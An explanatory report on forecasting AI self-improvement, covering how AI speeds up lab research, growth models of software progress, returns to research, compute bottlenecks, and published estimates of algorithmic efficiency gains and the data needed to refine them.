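# Forecasting AI self-improvement: the data needed and the measurements of AI research productivity that exist

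## How AI could speed up its own development

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do parts of the work of developing AI, from writing code to choosing experiments. If the resulting systems are better at that work than their predecessors, the next round of development can go faster. This feedback is called recursive self-improvement, or RSI, though people disagree about how strong it has to be to count. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, a mathematician who worked alongside Alan Turing. Good argued in 1965 that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed every human intellectually would design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion." For decades there was little to measure, but by 2026 AI was doing a good part of the daily work at companies such as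 OpenAI and Anthropic, and both had begun to publish figures about it.

### From an idea to a trained model

A model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude gets its abilities from training, in which the company runs it over huge amounts of text and practice problems and adjusts its internal settings until it does well. Much of the research happens before the big training run, when researchers look for changes to the method that would improve the next model, test them in smaller experiments and keep what works. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's staff use AI, warns that a failure at any one step can hold up the whole process.

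AI research starts with choosing what to try, and people still do most of this. When OpenAI sorted the output of its coding agents (AI systems that write and run code over many steps on their own) by kind of work, high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude remains well behind people at choosing goals. As an early sign of change, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score higher on benchmarks, the field's standard tests, and sometimes beat human experts. However, picking the better of two existing ideas is easier than coming up with either.

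The next step is to turn the idea into an experiment by writing and debugging code and putting together a dataset. AI has made the most progress on this step. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

Large experiments run across many machines and have to be monitored for problems. According to OpenAI figures reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the company's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model. Agents can also fix failures. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude the problem with little explanation. Claude tested settings one at a time and found the faulty one in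 about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days.

Once the experiments have run, AI systems chart the results and look for patterns across runs, while people still judge which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Finally, the company combines the changes that worked and commits to a full-size training run. At OpenAI, people decide whether to scale up, pause or release.

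Coding is a smaller part of AI research and development than outsiders tend to assume. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, divides the work into more than sixty tasks, grouped under deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The title refers to O\*NET, the US catalogue of occupations and their tasks. The researchers also graded each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it with little or no human involvement. The grades are their own judgement, and they call them quite subjective.

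### Compute and software

Compute is calculation done on chips. Training compute is the amount used to train a model. Research compute is the amount a laboratory uses for experiments, excluding final training runs and serving users. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute on experiments and 10% on final training runs.

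Software progress is improvement in what a given amount of compute can achieve, through better algorithms, data and training methods. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Some software progress is much harder to express in terms of compute. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, gives the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI made by adapting an existing model to hold a useful conversation. Nobody has a good way to estimate how much compute that change was worth.

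Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from software progress since some reference date. Suppose a laboratory trains one model with 100 units of compute and another a year later with 300. In the meantime, its researchers find methods that need only a third as much compute for the same result. The second model has an effective compute of 900, because the laboratory would have needed 900 units to make an equally good model with the old methods. Effective compute has grown ninefold, with a factor of three from chips and a factor of three from research. AI that does research directly affects only the research factor.

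### The loop and what slows it

Better models speed up AI research, which makes software more efficient, and more efficient software produces better models from the same chips. This feedback loop is faster than a second one, in which better models bring in more revenue and developers use it to buy more chips.

Even if AI helps speed up its own development, progress may not keep accelerating. Cunningham and fellow economists use a growth equation to ask what would happen if the number of human researchers and chips stayed fixed. Progress would keep speeding up if doubling software efficiency more than doubled the amount of further efficiency gained each month. If it less than doubled that amount, each doubling would take longer than the last and the speed-up would fade, even with AI still helping.

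Each round of AI improvement may well bring less than the one before, because ideas get harder to find. Researchers pick the easy improvements first, and each later gain takes more effort. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required an ever-growing amount of research. AI could increase the supply of research effort, since a laboratory with enough chips can run many more copies of a model than it could hire people. Researchers at Forethought found that AI software had probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it had been growing. In their model, this means that feedback would overcome diminishing returns once AI did all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the feedback is currently too weak to do so, though it is rising. These results are compatible because Forethought's applies to a fully automated laboratory,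 and today's laboratories are not fully automated.

Compute is the other constraint, because testing ideas takes chips. A thousand AI researchers sharing the chips of a hundred human researchers would spend much of their time waiting, though perhaps they could compensate by choosing experiments more carefully. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily research labour replaces research compute, using data on four laboratories from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu themselves, call the findings inconclusive.

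Forethought's researchers expect better algorithms to make experiments cheaper, which would loosen the constraint, and to shorten the months that each new model takes to train. Training time matters for the most extreme forecasts. A quantity that grows exponentially doubles at regular intervals. When growth is faster than exponential, each doubling takes less time than the last, but the quantity does not necessarily shoot towards infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues mathematically that capability can do so only if the time needed to go round the loop rapidly approaches zero.

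A real acceleration could also be brief. AI will probably help more with some parts of training than with others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" as a result. Suppose a training process has two necessary parts that each use 50 units of compute. If AI improves one part so that it needs only a tenth of the compute, the total drops from 100 units to 55. Further improvements to that part can save at most 5 more units, so larger gains have to wait until AI starts to improve the other part.

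### Ninety percent of the code

Reports about AI doing AI research often confuse the share of tasks automated, the time saved, the speed of software progress and the overall speed at which models improve. A hypothetical laboratory with invented numbers shows how much these can differ.

In this laboratory, AI writes 90% of the code. Before AI, a researcher there spent 12 hours of a 40-hour week coding and the other 28 choosing experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues. AI has therefore taken over 10.8 hours of the week's work, or 27% of the job.

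A researcher who used to spend 12 hours of a 40-hour week coding still spends 4 hours on it with AI, writing the tenth of the code that AI does not write, instructing the AI and checking its work. The same week's work therefore takes 32 hours. *Labour uplift*, meaning how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it, is 40 divided by 32, or 1.25. Even if coding took no time, labour uplift would reach only 1.43, because the other 28 hours of work would remain. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Anthropic encountered this limit when human code review became a bottleneck.

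If experiments are already waiting for chips, researchers who work 1.25 times as fast will find improvements less than 1.25 times as fast. If, for example, software progress speeds up by 10%, gains that used to take eleven months will take ten. Training compute will still grow at the same rate, because faster coding does not make chips arrive sooner. A laboratory that used to triple both its training compute and its software efficiency each year would then increase its effective compute about tenfold a year instead of ninefold.

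*Acceleration* is the present growth rate of AI capability divided by its growth rate in an earlier period. If capability rises by the same amount with every doubling of effective compute, acceleration here, where AI writes nine-tenths of the code, is about 1.05, which means models improve about 5% faster than in the earlier period.

The last figure would be much larger with spare chips, or if the job consisted mostly of coding. People go wrong when they infer one quantity from another. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. By contrast, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, was estimating acceleration. Salvaggio reports its estimate that Anthropic's models had improved in one year by as much as used to take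 two.

Cunningham and colleagues divide overall capability into the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms and the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Models could improve faster at tasks where a computer can check the answer, including much of AI research, than at other work.

### What people mean by recursive self-improvement

Under the loosest definition, recursive self-improvement is any process in which AI systems contribute to better AI systems. The programmer Willison (2026) uses the term for AI systems helping to train their successors, and METR lists Andrej Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk among those who use it loosely. By this standard, recursive self-improvement is already happening. But nearly every technology would also qualify. People have long used computers to design computers, for example.

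Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, according to METR. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote Anthropic's account, use it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. They say that AI cannot yet do this. Clark has elsewhere called full autonomy the "maximalist" version and distinguished it from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the labs' productivity. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes both in a collection of definitions that begins with Good's.

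Full autonomy and faster-than-exponential growth can each happen without the other. A laboratory could automate all of its research and still see progress slow as ideas got harder to find, and growth could become faster than exponential while people still chose the research problems. OpenAI writes of its progress toward "RSI" without saying which meaning it intends or, as Willison noticed, spelling out the abbreviation. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term in their technical work and instead use *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning that AI is enough to keep progress speeding up without any growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs.

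### Why the forecast matters

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This could speed up progress slightly or bring several years of progress in one, and the two outcomes would require very different preparation. Chan and colleagues note that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research, because safety is harder to measure, and that institutions already take years to respond to new technology. In the laboratories, AI could produce experiments and code faster than people can check them. It could also help with the checking, since AI agents leave much fuller records of their work than human researchers do.

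Forethought's researchers note that most proposals for governing AI rely on hardware, for example by requiring safety tests for models trained with more than a set amount of compute. If rapid software progress lets developers build equally capable models with far less compute, such a threshold would soon miss the models it was meant to cover. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September 2026 for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

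There is little data for choosing between these forecasts. Chan and colleagues observe that existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering rather than the choice of research ideas. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much compute AI companies use to run AI models for their own research. METR, whose researchers helped draw up a list of data to request, says the companies could release much more than they do.

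## The quantities a forecast depends on

### The growth equation

Most quantitative forecasts of AI self-improvement build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research improves technology. For AI software it reads:

A′/A = c · A^(−β) · R^λ

A is software efficiency and A′ is its increase per month, so A′/A is its monthly growth rate. R is research effort, which combines the work of people and AI systems with the experiments they run. The constant c sets the starting pace.

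The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 1 and a fixed research effort, the growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles. A laboratory that doubled its efficiency in one year would need two years for the next doubling and four for the one after that.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much progress speeds up when more research is done in parallel. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses a λ of 0.6, which means that doubling the research effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast.

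Dividing λ by β gives r, the *returns to research*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If cumulative effort grows fourfold (two doublings) while efficiency grows eightfold (three doublings), r is 1.5. Forecasters like r because they can estimate it from history without knowing λ or β. When research effort grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of efficiency settles at r times that rate. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* instead uses r for 1 + λ − β, which gives different values but the same threshold of 1.

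### When AI does all the research

A laboratory's AI labour is its compute multiplied by its software efficiency. If AI does all the research on fixed hardware, doubling efficiency therefore doubles research effort. R is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes A′/A = c · A^(λ−β), with a different constant c. The bigger workforce speeds up the next doubling by a factor of 2^λ, while harder problems slow it down by a factor of 2^β, so each doubling takes 2^(β(1−r)) times as long as the last.

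Suppose that β is 1 and the first doubling takes 4 months. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, then take the following times:

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.5 months | 1.1 months | 23 months |
| 1.0 | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 4.6 months | 14 months | 81 months |

A small error in r changes the forecast from about two years to nearly seven, and existing data cannot rule out an error of this size. If research effort has been tripling each year, r = 1.2 means efficiency has been growing 3.7-fold a year, and r = 0.8 means 2.4-fold. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of this growth from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. The estimates differ partly because they cover different model sizes and parts of training.

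A timetable depends on β as well as r, so even a perfect measurement of r would not be enough to give one. With β at 0.25, the middle value in Forethought's forecast, the ten doublings take 34 months if r is 1.2 and 47 months if it is 0.8. The gap is much narrower because each doubling changes the pace less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates that with r between 1.2 and 1.9, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. This assumes that r stays constant and that nothing else slows progress.

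### What else the forecast needs

The worked example leaves out the compute that experiments need. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily labour can replace compute. Suppose the two start out equally important, and AI then multiplies labour by 100 while compute stays the same. If σ is 1, research effort grows tenfold. If σ is 0.5, research effort almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour can raise it beyond twice its starting level. Progress would then slow even with a high r, unless better methods reduced the compute that experiments need.

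Whitfill and Wu could not determine σ from historical data, but a laboratory could learn more about it by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest replacing some of the people with AI agents. A laboratory could also ask its research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

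The exponent λ may also change once a laboratory has millions of AI researchers. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements in sequence. Standard models nevertheless let progress become arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Better tools raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. If this number rises more slowly than the number of AI researchers, an explosion could come later, or progress could settle at a faster but steady rate. To measure the limit, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and finding the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's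 work.

Until AI does all the research, a forecaster also needs to know how labour uplift grows as models become more capable. One measurement can't show this, because researchers who work 1.5 times as fast with today's model might work 1.6 or 3 times as fast with the next. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents a model with 8 parameters, a simplification of the AI Futures Model, which has 33. When METR varied the model's parameters, β and the speed of automation changed the predicted date the most. A laboratory could measure the growth of uplift by randomly assigning researchers to older and newer models, comparing how much they get done, and repeating the trial with each release.

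Growth in compute can matter as much as r. The example held hardware fixed, but laboratories keep buying chips, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the compute running AI researchers tripled every year, with r = 0.8 and everything else as before, ten doublings would take about 26 months instead of 81.

Compute is easier to forecast a year or two ahead than the other quantities, because data centres take time to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a very large one takes one to three years. Construction schedules therefore give some advance indication of total compute, but only a company's own records could show how it will divide its chips among training, experiments and running AI researchers.

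Finally, a forecast depends on how much software can improve before it reaches a limit. Forethought guesses that software would be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) below that limit when research is first fully automated. A person learns with perhaps 10^24 calculations in a lifetime, while training the first AI able to automate research might take 10^28, so matching human efficiency would account for about four of those orders of magnitude. The rest would come from learning more efficiently than the brain, and is much more speculative.

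In Forethought's model, r falls steadily as software approaches its efficiency limit and reaches zero there. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after software has gained a sixth of the orders of magnitude between its starting efficiency and the limit. Progress would therefore accelerate only until efficiency had risen tenfold if the limit is 6 orders of magnitude away, or nearly 500-fold if it is 16 away. Nobody can observe the limit in advance, but researchers could check whether and how much r falls with each further tenfold gain in efficiency.

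### How strong the feedback is today

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists that includes METR's Parker Whitfill, wanted a condition that they could check against today's partly automated laboratories. Their paper, which came out in July 2026 and which they revised in September, breaks the feedback into three factors. Progress keeps accelerating without extra people or chips if:

r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to software efficiency) > 1

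Each response is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. With full automation on fixed hardware, doubling efficiency doubles research effort, so the last two factors multiply to 1 and the condition is r > 1. When AI does only part of the research, the same doubling adds less effort, so r has to be higher.

Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 for their calibration, assuming that software efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. A doubling of training compute has typically come with a rise of about 4.5 points, and they assume that a doubling of software efficiency does the same. The feedback then sustains itself only if a 4.5-point rise also doubles research effort, or roughly 15% more effort per point.

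Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. They start from a survey that Anthropic published with its model Claude Mythos Preview, in which the company's staff estimated that AI sped them up about fourfold. They spread this speed-up over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when it was still unclear whether AI helped engineers. Cunningham and colleagues think that fourfold is very likely an overestimate. But 9% is an average over a period in which the benefit per point was probably rising, so it may understate the recent benefit.

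The result also depends heavily on the choice of r. If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, the highest estimate on their list, and research effort threefold, r is about 2.1. The threshold then drops to about 7% per point, and the same 9% would exceed it. In a METR note, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and name the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link. The full paper reports almost no usable evidence on how research effort responds to capability.

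### The wish list

Cunningham and colleagues also list data that would help fill these gaps. Most of these data could come only from the laboratories. The table shows which quantity each item would help estimate.

| Data or study | Quantity | Gap in public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Growth in software efficiency, needed for r; growth in training compute | Recent figures are scarce and uncertain |
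| Staff numbers by role and seniority | Human part of research effort, needed for r | Headcounts mix researchers with other staff |
| Spending on research compute, by area and over time | Experimental part of research effort, needed for r | Its share of all research spending is unknown |
| Spending on compute to run AI for research | AI part of research effort; response of effort to capability | No data |
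| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | Growth in research effort as a whole | No series over time; chip prices fall while wages do not |
| Trials or manager surveys on extra staff and extra compute | σ | Historical estimates are inconclusive |
| Randomised trials of more capable models | Growth of labour uplift with capability | Staff estimates are hard to interpret |
| Updated comparison of training compute with compute for running models | Value of a better model against more copies of the old one | Estimates are old and combine unlike tasks |
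| Results of AI agents on real training problems, by amount spent | AI's own contribution to research | Benchmark questions differ from real work |
| Staff interviews about AI's weaknesses | Tasks that still hold research back | No agreed way to describe the weaknesses |
| Efficiency gains at several model sizes | Response of capability to software efficiency | Estimates assume equal gains at every size |
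| Capability scores across a wide range of effective compute | Change in that response as software improves | No direct estimates |
| Compute for post-training, the stage after a model's main training run | Response of capability to training compute | Companies publish little about this stage |
| Spending on data | Growth in training data | Very few estimates |
| Company revenue over time | Money available for more compute | Revenue captures only part of AI's value |
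| Effect of better models on the cost of raising money | Growth in compute | Investors, more than customers, fund the spending |
| AI use by task, together with firms' output | Effect of AI on the wider economy | Records of use and output are not linked |

Several items concern spending because research effort has no natural unit in which researchers and chips can be added together. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the growth rates of people, research compute and AI labour, weighting each by its share of spending. They reason that a company minimising its costs will spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes. If the company misjudges those contributions, the shares still reflect what it believes them to be.

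The shares matter because they affect the estimate of research effort, and therefore r. Suppose that in one year a laboratory doubles its staff, triples its research compute and increases its use of AI for research tenfold. If it spends 30% of its budget on staff, 60% on research compute and 10% on AI, its research effort has tripled. If the shares are 20%, 50% and 30%, its effort has quadrupled. If software efficiency tripled in the same year, r is 1.0 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. In the earlier example, these values of r correspond to 40 months and 81 months.

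AI's share could be changing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI did not give the starting share, so outsiders cannot tell whether this has changed total research effort much. Chan, Winter and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending, and GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, has its own list of 14 metrics. No item on the economists' list would directly show how far software is from its limit.

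### From inputs to a forecast

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, who wrote Forethought's forecast in August 2025, show how such inputs combine. They start from the moment when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. Compute stays constant from then on, and nobody pauses to check the results. They give four quantities a range:

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High |
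|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| r, adjusted for fixed research compute | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limit, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from parallel labour (λ × labour's share of research effort) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A computer draws one value from each range, simulates what follows, and repeats this with many other draws. Davidson and Houlden assume that software had been doubling every three months. They count a gain in capability as a doubling if it is as useful as running twice as many copies. With an initial speed-up of 8, the first doubling after full automation takes about 11 days. With the middle value of each range, the next doubling takes about 3% less time. The program then lowers r slightly, because software is closer to its limit, and calculates another doubling.

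At least three years of AI progress happened within one year in 57% of the simulations, and at least ten years of progress did in 18%. Davidson and Houlden round these to about 60% and 20% and advise against trusting more than one digit. A "year of progress" includes past gains from both software and extra compute. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of past progress to software, so three years of progress from software alone require six years' worth of software improvement.

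An initial speed-up of six is therefore enough to produce three years of progress in one year, even if progress never accelerates further. About 60% of the values in Davidson and Houlden's range for the speed-up are at least that high. The headline figure thus depends on the initial speed-up as well as on r, and there is little evidence for the speed-up. Davidson and Houlden based their range on a survey of five researchers, estimates of how much researchers would slow down with less compute, and a simple economic model. Most of these methods gave values between 10 and 28, but Davidson and Houlden set the middle of their range lower because weaker AI systems may already have made the easy improvements by then.

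The middle value for r is also sensitive to assumptions. Davidson and Houlden began with an estimate of 1.4 from image recognition, raised it to 4 to account for more capable models and better post-training, and then cut it to 1.2, mainly because hardware is fixed and ideas get harder to find. They also set σ to 1, which means a shortage of compute slows research but doesn't cap it. If σ were well below 1, as in the earlier example, much of the predicted speed-up would disappear.

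When they assumed that AI's contribution builds up gradually instead of arriving all at once, the chance of three years' progress in one year was 59%, and the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32%. They attribute the rise to the more optimistic values they used for both r and the limit in that version.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) does not assume full automation. Its model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of compute. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If AI only learns to do more tasks, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over all of them.

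Tadepalli estimates a return to research for each kind of progress, with 1 again as the threshold. The estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, but both have wide ranges that extend below 1. Progress accelerated without limit in 49% of the simulations. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so the true chance could be lower.

Tadepalli also calculated which measurement would be most useful. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations with the fastest fifth of efficiency progress and in none of those with the slowest fifth. Whitfill and Cunningham are instead most unsure about the effect of better models on research. Tadepalli infers this effect from METR's time horizons, which track the length of tasks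 that AI can complete, and assumes that they are a good guide to AI's share of research work. If that assumption holds, efficiency is the more urgent thing to measure.

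## Benchmark gains per unit of compute

Researchers infer software efficiency from the compute used to train models. They choose a test score, find the least training compute needed to reach it at two dates, and take the ratio. Suppose a model needed at least 8 × 10^23 training calculations to score 60% in January 2024, but only 5 × 10^22 in January 2026. The requirement fell 16-fold in two years, so software efficiency quadrupled each year, or doubled every six months. Faster or cheaper chips do not affect the result, because the method counts calculations rather than hours or dollars.

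Two models rarely get exactly the same score. Researchers with enough chips can train each method at several sizes, plot score against compute, and read off the compute needed for any score. Most published estimates instead use models that other people trained, and either compare models with roughly equal scores or fit one equation to all of them.

### Fixed capability and the frontier

Tracking the compute needed to reach a fixed benchmark score shows how quickly training for an existing ability becomes more efficient. A forecast of self-improvement depends more on progress at the frontier, meaning how much extra compute the old methods would need to match the best new model. This is harder to measure because companies do not use outdated methods for frontier-scale training runs.

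Gains in compute efficiency at a fixed score can differ greatly from gains at the frontier. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch AI, describes how DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the earlier language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. At a fixed score, this is a more than thirtyfold gain in compute efficiency. But the developer needs the large model first, so distillation does little to advance the frontier.

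Estimates of how quickly image recognition has become more compute-efficient vary with the method used. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained later models until they matched the performance of AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. The compute needed fell 44-fold by 2019, so efficiency doubled roughly every 16 months. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI fitted a statistical model of how performance depends on compute, data and time, and estimated that efficiency doubled every 9 months.

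Over seven years, OpenAI's rate gives a gain of about 40-fold and Epoch AI's rate about 650-fold. With the same figures for research effort, Epoch AI's rate would make the estimated returns to research almost twice as high. OpenAI's estimate is for a level of performance that newer models had long surpassed, while Epoch AI's fitted curve also uses data from stronger models. The statistical assumptions differ too, so the choice of performance level may not explain the whole gap.

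### Estimates for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied Epoch AI's approach to text. They collected about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each one predicted passages from Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank, another standard collection of text. The measure is *loss*, which is lower when a model predicts better. Loss falls as a model gets more parameters (its adjustable internal settings), N, and more training text, D:

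loss = a/N^p + b/D^q

Ho and colleagues replaced the parameter count N with N·e^(gt) and the amount of training text D with D·e^(ht), where t is years since a reference date. Under this equation, a newer model performs like an older one with more parameters and more training text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so software efficiency grows at the combined rate g + h. In the best fit, efficiency doubled about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), or grew nearly threefold a year.

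The equation assumes that all laboratories have equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill objected that some have better algorithms and data than others. If those laboratories also have the most compute, the fit cannot easily separate the effect of better software from the effect of more compute. In the 2026 review, Ho accepts that true growth might be up to nine times slower and calls the objection potentially devastating.

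Newer estimates cover more recent models and include some post-training. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports algorithmic progress of 16- to 60-fold a year, based on models from 2023 to 2025. At each level of capability, MIRI fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one capability scale, which allows comparisons between models that have no test in common. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker fitted a separate statistical model. In a review, Ho compares these estimates and adds a personal best guess that covers all stages of training.

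| Estimate | Stage of training | Growth in efficiency per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training (the main run on text) | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Mostly pre-training | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pre-training | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, overall guess | Mostly pre-training | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

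The range for the 2024 study is wider than the original range because Ho recalculated it with newer data. MIRI's figure is the highest partly because it measures catch-up at fixed levels of capability, where distillation helps most. The tenfold figure is a judgement that Ho says might change from day to day. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which lists the organisation's work on the subject up to late 2026, contains no newer estimate of the overall rate.

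### Gains that appear only at large scale

If software improves tenfold a year, models released six years apart should differ a millionfold in efficiency. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, do not seem to differ by that much. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested individual changes to try to find where the gains came from.

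Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and swapped out its modern components one at a time. Most of the components saved less than half of the compute. Together, the components and the switch from the LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced, improved efficiency 7.9-fold, compared with 21.7-fold if their separate gains are multiplied. Adding published estimates for the improvements they could not test still left the total below 100-fold at small scale. The 2024 study's growth rate implies about 22,000-fold.

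Much of the difference could come from scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, the Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at an easy target and 29-fold at a harder one that took more compute to reach. They extended the curves to 2023 training budgets and got a 352-fold advantage. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text, contributed a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. The product is about 3,360, and the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88% of the doublings in that total.

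The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10^17 calculations, but the curves are extrapolated to about 10^22, so a small error in their slopes would change the result a lot.

If gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method researchers choose for comparison. Suppose a laboratory trains a larger Transformer each year with an unchanged recipe. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the model's efficiency relative to an LSTM would appear to grow 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with size. Compared with a slightly simpler Transformer, the model would stay twice as efficient, so measured progress would be zero.

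Whether better algorithms help at every scale matters for a feedback loop running on fixed hardware. The usual measure of effective compute assumes that they do. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. Automated researchers could then greatly improve algorithms but see little benefit until more chips arrived. Limited compute may also make the improvements harder to find. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, University of Chicago researchers found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate.

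However, scale cannot fully explain the gains. Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before the review although training compute did not grow much, and thinks better data is a more likely explanation.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

Some software progress comes from cleaner or more relevant training text, although people often call all of it "algorithmic" progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that few recent changes to algorithms have had a massive effect and that better data has had a much larger effect than most of them.

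Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models from scratch to compare the gains from newer training text with the gains from newer recipes for building models. They took one published recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then combined recipes and texts from different years. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest compute budget, 10^19 calculations, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text improved efficiency 12-fold, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe improved it 3.7-fold.

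The combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold. As in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the improvements achieve less together than their separate gains would suggest.

The split between data and recipes could differ in a frontier model. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, so filtering may help them more. Much of the work on recipes also went into making very large training runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment cannot measure. The results also depend on the choice of test. One collection, the Pile, did worse than the 2019 text, perhaps because its patents, legal opinions and computer code helped little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

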